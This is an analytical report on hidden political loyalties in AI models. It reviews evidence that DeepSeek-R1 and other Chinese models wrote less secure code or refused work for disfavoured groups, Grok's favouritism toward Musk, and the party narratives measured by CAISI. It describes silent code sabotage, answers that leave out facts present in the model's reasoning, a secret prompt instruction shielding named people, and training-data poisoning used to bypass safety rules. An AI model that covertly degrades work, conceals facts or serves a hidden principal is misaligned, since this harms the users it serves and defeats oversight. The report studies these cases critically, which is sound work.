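| Control system in Tibet and plain prompt | 27.2% and 19% | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Control system in Tibet and control system with no group | 27.2% and 22.8% | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Control system for Islamic State and control system with no group | 42.1% and 22.8% | 19.3 | About 3.4 |

(The last row assumes that R1 wrote only about 98 programs for Islamic State, because it refused 61 per cent of requests that mentioned the group.)

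With the closer control, chance would produce a gap as large as Tibet's about one time in four. The Islamic State result is much stronger, but it is weak evidence of loyalty to China, since many governments and companies would want a model to resist helping that group. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, Western models also refuse prompts about terrorism, though they answer those about Falun Gong.

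CrowdStrike may have better evidence than its headline example. Its lists contain 13 named organisations, 11 general descriptions such as "a healthcare provider", and eight places or groups. The total of 121 versions fits a design that combined every general description (or none) with every place or group (or none), and used each named organisation alone. Tibet would then appear in 12 versions, with 3,000 responses in total. The difference between these and the 3,000 responses that named no place or group would have a standard error of about one point, so a real gap of three points would be statistically significant even after correction for eight comparisons. The claim about Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong may rest on such a comparison. But CrowdStrike published neither the counts for each version nor any p-values, so outsiders cannot check it.

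It is also unclear how much the judge's errors affected the results. A person scored 85 randomly chosen responses, and the judge identified vulnerable code correctly in 91 per cent of them. Its error rate was therefore about as large as the gap it was measuring. Errors that differed between groups could have created a false gap, and 85 responses, fewer than one for each version of the prompt, are too few to rule that out. The judge also may not have been blind to whom a program was for, since the program's text can name the customer.

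### A failed attempt to repeat it

Kroiz and Singh, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, tried to reproduce the effect. They compared two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers with a control on 20 tasks, making five attempts at each. Their judge, using a five-point scale, found no noticeable difference. They then replaced the scale with a yes-or-no question about a specific weakness, such as whether an intruder could insert commands into a database, and again found no noticeable difference.

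The failure to find a significant difference is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, because each group had only about 100 programs. Even if CrowdStrike were right and the true rates were 19 and 27.2 per cent, an experiment of that size would find a significant difference only about 28 per cent of the time.

An effect was even harder to detect because about 85 per cent of R1's programs in their data were vulnerable without any trigger, which left little room for a rise. If a trigger increased the odds of a flaw by the same factor as in CrowdStrike's figures, the rate would rise from 85 to about 90 per cent. An experiment with 100 programs per group would detect that increase less than one time in five.

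The high baseline surprised readers of the post, and Kroiz suggested that the tasks might be too difficult or the judge's instructions poor. One commenter read the programs and concluded that R1's code really was that insecure. The baseline was 85 per cent in one experiment and 19 per cent in another, so the rate probably depends heavily on the choice of tasks and on what counts as vulnerable. CrowdStrike published its list of prompt additions, but not its 50 tasks or the judge's instructions, so nobody else can run the same test.

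The most informative part of the replication used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests that Meta and CrowdStrike built. An ordinary program checked the code for known weaknesses, which avoided relying on a potentially biased judge. Kroiz and Singh again saw no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control. If the true rates had matched CrowdStrike's, a test with 282 programs per group would have had a 64 per cent chance of detecting a difference.

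Kroiz and Singh also gave R1 programming problems unrelated to security. It seemed to solve them normally even when the prompt was openly hostile to the Communist Party, and began refusing only when the prompt linked the customer to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". Any loss of quality may therefore be specific to security, or too small to notice in these problems. They acknowledge that they have no background in security and that their failure may be due to their methods.

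R1's weights are public, so a larger test is possible. Testers would need about 1,500 programs per group to distinguish 22.8 from 27.2 per cent, if they chose a single comparison in advance.

### Newer Chinese models

In May 2026, the American consultancy Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told the code was for the US government. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) describes one test in which Booz Allen asked for an internal administration tool, first for a generic user and then for a US government agency. A separate test measured how often each model refused US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China.

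| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals of sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

The score of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a much newer model than R1, hardly changed. Kimi's did not change, and its code had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, including Claude. These results do not suggest that Chinese models in general write worse code for Americans. According to Tom's Hardware, R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers in CrowdStrike's tests.

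Qwen's result is the most striking, but Booz Allen gives too little detail to judge it properly. The technical appendix to its report, *What's in America's Code?*, describes 3,389 test runs, of which the researchers scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. The appendix attributes this to refusals, but refusals can hardly explain all of the unscored 70 per cent, since the five models' average refusal rate was only 35 per cent even on the sensitive tasks. The researchers repeated key tests up to 15 times, and did not publish the number of programs behind each percentage or any margins of error.

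Suppose that each change compares 15 programs with 15 others, and that a program has three flaws on average (an invented figure). Each group would have about 45 flaws, and the two totals would typically differ by about 20 per cent by chance. The changes for MiniMax, DeepSeek and Claude could all be due to chance, but an increase of 130 per cent would be very hard to explain that way.

But something other than nationality might explain the difference. The government prompt mentions a federal agency while the neutral prompt mentions no customer, and a model might write a different kind of program for any large public body. Booz Allen's list of prompts includes a Chinese government agency, which would have been a much better control, but the published charts do not use it.

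A more recent test did compare customers from the two countries. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder's code was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable when it was for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese organisation. This is the most relevant comparison so far for a loyalty to China. The effect is much smaller than 130 per cent, although the two figures measure different things. If 20 per cent of the programs for the Chinese organisation were hackable (an invented rate), the rate for the US contractor would be about 24 per cent, and a test would need roughly 1,850 programs for each customer to detect the difference reliably.

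There is less evidence on DeepSeek's latest models. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports on 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing. They tested whether the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or manipulate people, not whether it writes worse code for certain customers. In the week after its release in October 2026, the model was the most used on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models. Even a small bias in a model that popular could affect a lot of software.

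### Personas without a political enemy

If any irrelevant detail about a user made code less secure, the results for Tibet and the US government would be less suspicious. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B solve 1,055 programming puzzles for 18 invented developers, who differed in nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender and experience. They also used a neutral prompt that described no developer.

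A standard security checker found no systematic pattern. It raised 40 warnings, all low-severity, in about 20,000 Gemini programs, and 916 warnings in 16,117 GPT-OSS programs. The GPT-OSS warnings ranged from 34 to 71 per developer, compared with 48 for the neutral prompt. A count of 71 is rather high for chance alone, but one program can set off several warnings, which makes such extremes more likely.

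This result does little to contradict CrowdStrike or Booz Allen. Neither model was Chinese, and none of the developers belonged to a group that the models' makers or their governments had an obvious reason to disfavour. Programming puzzles also rarely involve passwords, payments or databases, so they give a model few opportunities to write insecure code.

The study shows how easily a technical problem can look like favouritism. When the prompt described a developer, Gemini solved an average of 1.5 percentage points fewer puzzles than with the neutral prompt, while GPT-OSS solved 4.5 points more. But GPT-OSS often ran out of space before finishing an answer, on 275 puzzles with the neutral prompt and about 200 for the typical developer. The published success rates are shares of all 1,055 puzzles, so unfinished answers seem to count as failures. Having fewer of them could by itself explain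 GPT-OSS's apparent improvement.

### Who did the testing, and how the claims spread

CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both have a commercial interest in these findings. CrowdStrike sells security software and ends its article by inviting readers to try its product. Booz Allen, which works for the US government, calls for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure and promotes its own ability to test foreign models. These interests do not make the results wrong, and both companies published some findings that weakened their case. Booz Allen reported Kimi's good score, and CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its models to write insecure code. But the companies' interests are a good reason to want the raw counts, which neither has released.

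Other accounts were less careful. Booz Allen's report says it has no proof that the flaws were intentional, but the headline of its press release (2026) says that Chinese models "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code", which sounds like deliberate concealment. FDD, a Washington think tank, titled its piece on CrowdStrike's result *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* similarly suggests intent based on Booz Allen's result, and reports that the four Chinese companies did not respond to its questions.

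An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*, classifies the case as an incident, meaning that harm has occurred, rather than a hazard. The entry's explanation is AI-generated and relies on press reports of CrowdStrike's experiment. Neither the experiment nor the entry identifies a real organisation that used the flawed code, so the entry should not count as separate evidence of harm.

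In October 2026, the US government banned DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies. Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that agencies should also remove other companies' products that use DeepSeek. The ban reduces those agencies' exposure to any bias in the models, but it doesn't protect the Tibetan, Uyghur and Falun Gong organisations that CrowdStrike thought R1 served badly.

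### Refusals and silent flaws

The evidence that Chinese models refuse to help some groups is much clearer. R1 refused 45 per cent of CrowdStrike's requests to write code for Falun Gong, whereas Western models almost always complied. In some cases, R1 labelled Falun Gong sensitive in its written reasoning and then produced a detailed plan there, often with pieces of code, but its answer was only a one-line refusal. The researchers used no outside filter, so this behaviour must come from the model's weights.

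Booz Allen sensibly controlled its refusal test by asking models for similar software aimed at China and at Russia, such as a tool for detecting each country's hackers. If a model refuses only the China version, a general reluctance to do military or government work can't explain the refusal. Booz Allen says that every Chinese model refused the China version and complied with the Russia version "in all cases", but this cannot be literally true if DeepSeek refused only 8 per cent of the sensitive tasks. Two of the 11 China prompts in the appendix also have no Russian counterpart. One of them asks for a reporting service for Chinese whistleblowers, the kind of request that Booz Allen uses to illustrate its refusal rates. The general pattern still looks real, because the differences between the Chinese models and Claude are mostly large.

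A refusal can do harm. For example, MiniMax repeatedly refused to check a US weapons system's software for security flaws, and an automated process might treat a missing check as a passed one. But a chatbot user sees a refusal immediately and can switch to another model, or remove the group's name from the prompt and try again. Testers can also count refusals without judging code quality.

Users get no such warning when a model silently writes worse code. Suppose a Falun Gong organisation asks R1 for 1,000 programs. At CrowdStrike's rate, R1 would refuse 450 requests and write 550 programs, and the organisation would probably stop using it within a day. If the code were as bad as CrowdStrike's Tibet figure suggests, about 150 of the 550 programs would be vulnerable, compared with 105 at the baseline rate. The organisation would be unlikely to notice the extra 45. If R1 never refused, there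 would be 82 extra vulnerable programs, and the organisation would have no reason to stop using it.

Anyone who wanted to sabotage a group in this way would therefore train the model to be willing and polite. Booz Allen claims to have found something similar in models that cite a content rule in their private reasoning and then produce worse code without telling the user. Its main example is a MiniMax response to a request for air-defence software. In its reasoning, the model quoted a rule against military work, but it wrote the program anyway, with six references to software components that did not exist. This is one program, and Booz Allen selected it partly because it had more warnings than MiniMax's other responses of that type. The quoted reasoning shows that the model considered refusing, but it contains no plan to write bad code. The rule also concerned weapons in general, so it is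 not evidence of loyalty to China.

A model's refusal rate is a poor guide to whether it also degrades its work. Kimi refused about a third of Booz Allen's sensitive tasks, but its code was no less secure for a US agency. Qwen refused about half, and its score for insecure code more than doubled. A buyer who asks each question only once would notice both models' refusals but could easily miss that Qwen's code was less secure. Booz Allen says most large companies test models this way by default before buying them.

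## Visible favouritism in deployed chatbots: Grok and Chinese models

A slant in plain text is easier to catch than insecure code because anyone who reads the answer can object to it. In 2025, people repeatedly caught Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, favouring Musk or pushing a political claim. Users and researchers have also caught Chinese chatbots repeating official government positions. These cases show how long an obvious bias lasts in a widely used product and what happens once people know about it.

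### Grok in 2025

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and promoted it as a "truth-seeking" chatbot. It soon embarrassed its owner by naming Musk and Donald Trump as people who deserved the death penalty. Within about a week of the release, users noticed a line in the system prompt telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the line. He said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out.

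Users found the line because they could read Grok's prompt, and Babuschkin called this proof that the system was working. However, The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) points out that the same prompt included an instruction never to display it.

Grok used to name Trump and Musk when asked who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network. On 13 April, The Decoder reported that both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now replied that the question was difficult and the evidence inconclusive, however the journalist phrased it. The new answer would have seemed reasonable to anyone who had not seen the old one. The Decoder took the consistency of the replies as a sign of deliberate change, though routine retraining might have had the same effect.

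By May, many X users were asking Grok to settle their arguments, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In the next episode, which was hard to miss, Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa on 14 May, whatever they had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this went on for a few hours, and that Grok gave one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

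xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, which Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide* quotes as directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI reversed it and promised extra checks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and later put its system prompts on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The instruction was meant for one topic but affected conversations about baseball, which is an extreme failure of selectivity. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, people would probably have taken longer to notice.

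xAI announced Grok 4 on 10 July, and users were complaining the same day that it consulted Musk's opinions. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that in one answer about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations concerned Musk's views. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour at his first attempt. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking which side it supported and requesting a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict, then answered "Israel".

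Grok did not always search for Musk's views. Another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own past statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that Grok also searched for Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not when someone asked for the best type of mango.

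The system prompt did not mention Musk. By 13 July, xAI had added a note that Grok should not automatically take its preferences from its developers' public statements, and had promised a fix to the model itself. Two days later the company announced another line, telling Grok to rely on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Users caught the behaviour quickly because the app displayed Grok's searches and reasoning. Otherwise they would have seen only the word "Israel", which an unbiased search might also have produced.

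Earlier in July, Grok had also posted antisemitic messages on X, though these served no obvious principal. PolitiFact quotes Musk as saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

In November, Grok insisted that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, does not report how long this lasted or what xAI changed, but he argues that such praise casts doubt on Grok's answers about matters in which Musk has an interest. The bias is obvious in the comparison with Jesus, but it would be much harder to recognise in a slightly generous account of one of Musk's companies.

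It is unclear whether the 2026 versions of Grok still favour Musk. The 2025 episodes are weak evidence because xAI can rewrite a prompt in minutes and had promised to change the model. Repeating Willison's question would show only whether Grok still searches for Musk's posts. Asking Grok the same questions about Musk and equally famous executives would be a better test, because training could have made it favour Musk even when it doesn't search for his posts.

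None of these episodes is a confirmed secret loyalty. The February instruction comes closest, because somebody deliberately wrote it, it protected two named people, and xAI had not announced it. But it was in a prompt that users could read, and xAI says the employee acted alone. The May instruction was also deliberate, but xAI did not say whose interests it was supposed to serve. Musk was the obvious beneficiary in July and November, but nobody has shown that anyone intended the behaviour.

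### Official narratives in Chinese models

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It tested political slant with 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI found slanted answers in both English and Chinese. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

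That ratio doesn't show how often a user would encounter such a narrative, since it could come from rates of 4 and 1 per cent or of 80 and 20 per cent. CAISI's next test, published in December 2025, is more informative because it reports an alignment score, the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, and even less in Spanish and Arabic. These scores can't be compared with the September results because CAISI had expanded its set of questions.

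Two more recent reports, CAISI (2026) on DeepSeek V4 Pro and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), give no scores for political narratives. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* nevertheless claims that CAISI has found ideological alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model". Kimi's result does not fit that claim, since it scored about the same in Chinese as the older DeepSeek R1-0528.

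CAISI's announcement of the DeepSeek results quotes the US commerce secretary saying "American AI dominates", so independent measurements are a useful check, and they also find a large difference. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) summarises a PNAS Nexus study of nine models' responses to 145 politically sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60 per cent of the time, and the Western ones at most 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did answer, they wrote less, and they disputed the question, left out important information or invented facts.

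CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, also ran its own experiment on whether the slant affects questions that are not about China. In April 2026, its researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, first in English and then in Mandarin. The researcher analysed Taiwan separately. Anthropic's Claude then rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how far material about China had displaced material about that country. For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon moved on to China's commitment to peace "under the leadership of the Communist Party". The table shows the share of answers that scored 2 or 3 on the ten topics with the most displacement.

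| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

These are the ten worst topics, so they exaggerate the overall problem. Across all 40 topics, 551 of the 5,760 English answers (slightly under 10 per cent) scored 2 or 3. Questions about food, geography and most economic subjects produced normal answers.

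The researcher also included no Western model for comparison, asked each question only once, and relied on a judge that may be less accurate in one language than the other. The models ran through OpenRouter, where the companies hosting them can add their own system prompts. But each percentage in the table is based on about 360 answers, so chance cannot explain a rise from 8 to 62 per cent.

The displacement depended on the topic and not on the country's relations with China, as expected of a crude bias that reacts only to the words "human rights" and cannot judge whether an answer helps Beijing. A strategic agent would have little reason to recite party slogans to someone asking about human rights in Estonia, since the answer gains Beijing almost nothing and makes the model look foolish.

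Because answers can vary by language, the people best placed to complain also may not see the worst ones. StopFake describes an audit in which Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's claims. Seven questions are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, but they show that an English-language audit can miss such answers.

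### How quickly people noticed

Users found Grok's searches for Musk's opinions within a day, and the "white genocide" replies lasted only hours. DeepSeek's slant also became public quickly. The company released R1 in January 2025, and on 29 January the Washington Times (2025) reported that the American security firm Promptfoo had put 1,156 questions to the model and found that it followed Communist Party restrictions. The US government took much longer to publish its findings. According to a former State Department official writing in Just Security, CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results then "languish[ed] internally for months".

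This record supports the view that crude loyalties are self-defeating, because a bias that reaches more people can do more harm but is also seen by more people who could report it. If a million people saw a blatantly slanted reply and only one in 10,000 posted a screenshot, there would still be 100 posts, more than enough for a journalist to investigate.

The argument works only if individual answers look wrong. Users noticed Grok's behaviour because they could read its instructions or watch its searches, or because its replies were irrelevant or absurd. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would avoid all of these signs. As with the older rigged systems, we also know only about the cases that somebody caught.

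Omissions are especially hard for users to spot. CEIAS describes research by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, who compared the words in DeepSeek's written reasoning with those in its final answers. Sensitive facts appeared in the reasoning, but the model left them out of the answer or rewrote them. A user who reads only the answer may find nothing false in it, and could object only if they already knew the missing fact.

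CEIAS also summarises an investigation by the China Media Project, a US-based research group, into the instructions that Alibaba's Qwen3 appeared to follow internally. For questions about China, these included "Focus on China's achievements and contributions to the world". For questions about the United States, Kenya and Belgium, the instructions were to answer neutrally and objectively. The investigators could see the difference only because they compared countries.

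### What exposure changed

Publicity ended the February instruction and the May replies and led xAI to change Grok's prompt in July, but it did not prevent further episodes. The checks xAI promised in May were meant to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, so they could not have caught July's behaviour, which arose without any instruction about Musk. The publicity also did not stop the Pentagon from making Grok available to its staff in September 2026, more than a year after users caught Grok consulting Musk's opinions.

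Public criticism has not removed the slant in the Chinese models. Their developers have a strong reason to keep it, because they have to satisfy Chinese censorship law. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash still refused politically sensitive questions or gave answers favourable to China about 18 months after Promptfoo's test. The argument that visible favouritism is self-defeating therefore also has to assume that whoever controls the model wants to correct it.

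People kept using these models too. CAISI reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models increased by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025, despite the early publicity about censorship. The rise partly reflects a low starting point, because R1 had only just come out. American companies also build products on Chinese models. According to Albergotti, the coding company Cursor drew criticism in March 2026 for basing its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's.

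People can keep using a biased model without being influenced by its bias. A programmer may know that a model gives bad answers about Tiananmen Square and reasonably not care. A company can also train the slant out, or train a new model on the biased one's answers without passing the slant on. The American company CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers to train a smaller model, then tested both with 152 pairs of prompts, each pairing a question about China with a similar one that did not mention it. The smaller model did not inherit the censorship. For example, DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the smaller one answered that evidence showed they existed. CrowdStrike, by contrast, reported that a model trained on R1's answers kept R1's bias, and in the experiments with unrelated text, models also passed on their preferences. CTGT tested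 only one pair of models and does not know why the censorship failed to transfer, so a company that trains its own model this way should still test the result.

Many customers may not do that testing, and their suppliers may not do it for them. Microsoft publicly claimed to have tested R1 when it began hosting the model. According to Just Security, Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves the risk assessment to customers.

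The greater danger is that a known political slant could affect work that does not look political. CTGT's chief executive told Albergotti that financial firms worry about how a model based on a Chinese one would describe risk in China's property market. CEIAS's experiment got normal answers to economic questions, but this offers little reassurance because the questions were about other countries. A tester could check for slant with matched controls, such as identical financial accounts for a Chinese property company and a foreign one.

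## Telling deliberate implantation from legal mandate and accident

Matched controls can show that a model treats one company or country better than another, but not why. Someone may have planted the slant, a law may have required it, or it may be an unintended result of training. People often skip this question. After CrowdStrike published its results on DeepSeek-R1's code, US congressman Darin LaHood told Politico that the results showed the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" to undermine American security. Uren, who reports the remark, thinks the technical findings do not entirely justify it. CrowdStrike had written that it lacked the information to assess the cause.

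### Three explanations for a slant

Implantation means someone deliberately gave the model a slant and did not disclose it. Legal mandate means the developer added the slant to obey a published law. Accident covers any unplanned slant, such as one caused by lopsided training text or by training for another purpose. A slant added under a secret government order would count as implantation, since users could not discover it by reading the law.

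| Question | Implantation | Legal mandate | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the model favour? | One principal, perhaps over others with the same fame and legal protection | Everyone and everything the law protects | Whoever the training text happens to praise, or nobody consistently |
| Do other companies' models share the slant? | Usually not, unless they collected the same poisoned data | Yes, if the same law applies to them | Often, if they trained on similar text |
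| When did it appear? | After a particular change to the data, weights or prompt | During training meant to satisfy the law | At any stage |
| What is in the developer's records? | A disguised or unexplained change, or a gap | Ordinary compliance work | No change aimed at this result |

None of these signs is conclusive. An attacker who wanted a Chinese model to favour Beijing could hide the poisoned examples among legitimate compliance data. An accidental loyalty can also have an obvious beneficiary, such as the developer's chief executive. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that loyalty to one's creator is common among the people and fictional characters in a model's training text.

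### China's rules and DeepSeek's political answers

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other central regulators issued rules for AI services such as chatbots, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023). The rules took effect that August. Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, according to the unofficial translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms.

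DeepSeek's slanted political answers are what one would expect from a company obeying these rules. Reporters Without Borders tested DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen for *Controlling information in the age of AI*, and concluded that the models were "clearly designed to prevent the circumvention of censorship". It is very unlikely that someone secretly planted the same loyalty in three rival companies' models. R1's written reasoning also suggests a mandate. Willison (2025) quotes a passage that includes a plan to emphasise China's policies on ethnic unity and "avoid any mention of controversies or allegations to stay compliant".

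The rules explain the slant abroad less completely. Article 2 limits them to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not appear to require DeepSeek to censor the weights that foreigners download. DeepSeek may have wanted to avoid the cost of training a second model. The answers would be the same if the government had asked for the slant in order to influence foreigners, so nobody could tell from them which explanation is true.

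VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* says, "DeepSeek knew. It built it. It shipped it." That is a reasonable inference about the censorship, since a company is unlikely to train a model to avoid whole subjects without knowing it. But it does not follow that DeepSeek knew about the security bugs.

### Possible causes of R1's insecure code

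Article 4 does not require a model to write insecure code for anyone. It also requires providers to take effective measures against discrimination by ethnicity, faith or region, so worse code for Uyghurs or Tibetans would seem to breach it. The authorities might not extend that protection to Falun Gong, which they have banned. If the effect is real, which CrowdStrike's published figures do not establish, it is more likely a side effect or sabotage than something the law directly required.

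CrowdStrike guesses that R1's worse code is a side effect of training it to follow the party's values. The training may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Falun Gong" with negative characteristics, so that it produces worse work when those words appear. On this account, nobody intended the effect on code, though the law required the training. CrowdStrike suggests that this might be emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example leads to bad behaviour in many unrelated areas.

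Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, among other things. Models trained on good advice did not become misaligned.

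The writer's apparent intentions in the training examples seem to matter more than the code itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same insecure code as security course material. Wang and colleagues also found an internal feature of GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the altered models behave better. One interpretation is that the model learns to imitate the kind of character who would give such answers. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of such broad effects as still contested.

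Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It was strongest in DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the same number of parameters as R1 (671 billion). That makes CrowdStrike's guess a little more plausible, though they did not test R1 itself.

CrowdStrike's explanation still differs from these experiments. Betley's team trained models on insecure code and the models became broadly malicious, whereas CrowdStrike proposes that political training led to insecure code, and only when the prompt mentions certain groups. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a closer comparison. Models trained to stop refusing requests about cybersecurity or safety sometimes became less likely to refuse requests in unrelated areas too, especially where their internal representations of the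 two subjects were similar. But compliance training adds refusals instead of removing them, and the experiment did not measure code quality.

Researchers could test the guess by training one copy of an open model on refusals and party positions about Falun Gong, training another on similar but neutral examples, and comparing the code that each writes for Falun Gong. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses benign controls of this kind and measures capability separately, an approach that would help distinguish a specific bias from a general loss of skill.

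R1's less secure code could have simpler, accidental causes. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes The Washington Post's report, in which CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers and other experts suggested that R1 may have trained on lower-quality code from regions such as Tibet. A Slashdot commenter thought that any irrelevant detail might distract the model, even a mention of a Monty Python film crew. CrowdStrike tested dozens of other descriptions, so its unpublished counts could show whether harmless ones had the same effect.

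The experts also listed deliberate sabotage under government orders as a possibility. Tom's Hardware quotes Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as saying that people had worried about this kind of bias "largely without evidence". Two months later, CrowdStrike said it was unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its models to write insecure code, but gave no reasons. Its results suggest some. R1's frequent refusals would probably have driven Falun Gong away, and the model wrote its most secure code for Americans, who would have been a more valuable target. But a saboteur might have wanted to win American customers first.

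A saboteur would not have to work for DeepSeek or the Chinese government. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that R1 trained on, and that this text later let users bypass the model's safety rules. Someone else could have planted insecure code linked to Tibet in the same way.

### What xAI's statements establish

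No known law required Grok to favour Elon Musk, so the main question is whether somebody intended it. xAI said that nobody had authorised the prompt changes of February and May 2025, but an unauthorised change can still be deliberate. An employee who secretly changes a model without permission is one of the main threats that defenders worry about.

The statements are also weak evidence that managers were not involved, because a company would probably say the same thing whether or not they were involved. A record of who made each change and who approved it would be much stronger evidence, and xAI is best placed to provide it.

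Grok's searches for Musk's opinions in July look more like an accident. Willison triggered them by asking which side "you" support, but not by asking which side "one" should support. A planted preference for Musk's views probably wouldn't depend on the pronoun, but a model that inferred its own opinions from its owner's might well behave this way. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that serving the chief executive's interests may have been a good way to earn reward during training. Someone could also have designed the rewards to produce that result, and we couldn't tell from Grok's answers whether anyone had.

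### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule shows how far a measured slant should change an investigator's opinion about its cause. Suppose that a Chinese model describes a certain senior official's record more favourably than those of comparable foreign politicians. (The official and all the numbers are invented.) Before the test, the investigator thought that any such slant had a 10 per cent chance of being planted, a 60 per cent chance of being required by law and a 30 per cent chance of being accidental. She thinks a pattern like this would appear half the time if the slant was planted or required by law, but only a tenth of the time if it was accidental. She multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the pattern, then divides each product by their total, 0.38. The chances become about 13 per cent for implantation, 79 per cent for legal mandate and 8 per cent for accident.

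| Explanation | Before the test | Chance of this pattern | Product | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implantation | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 13% |
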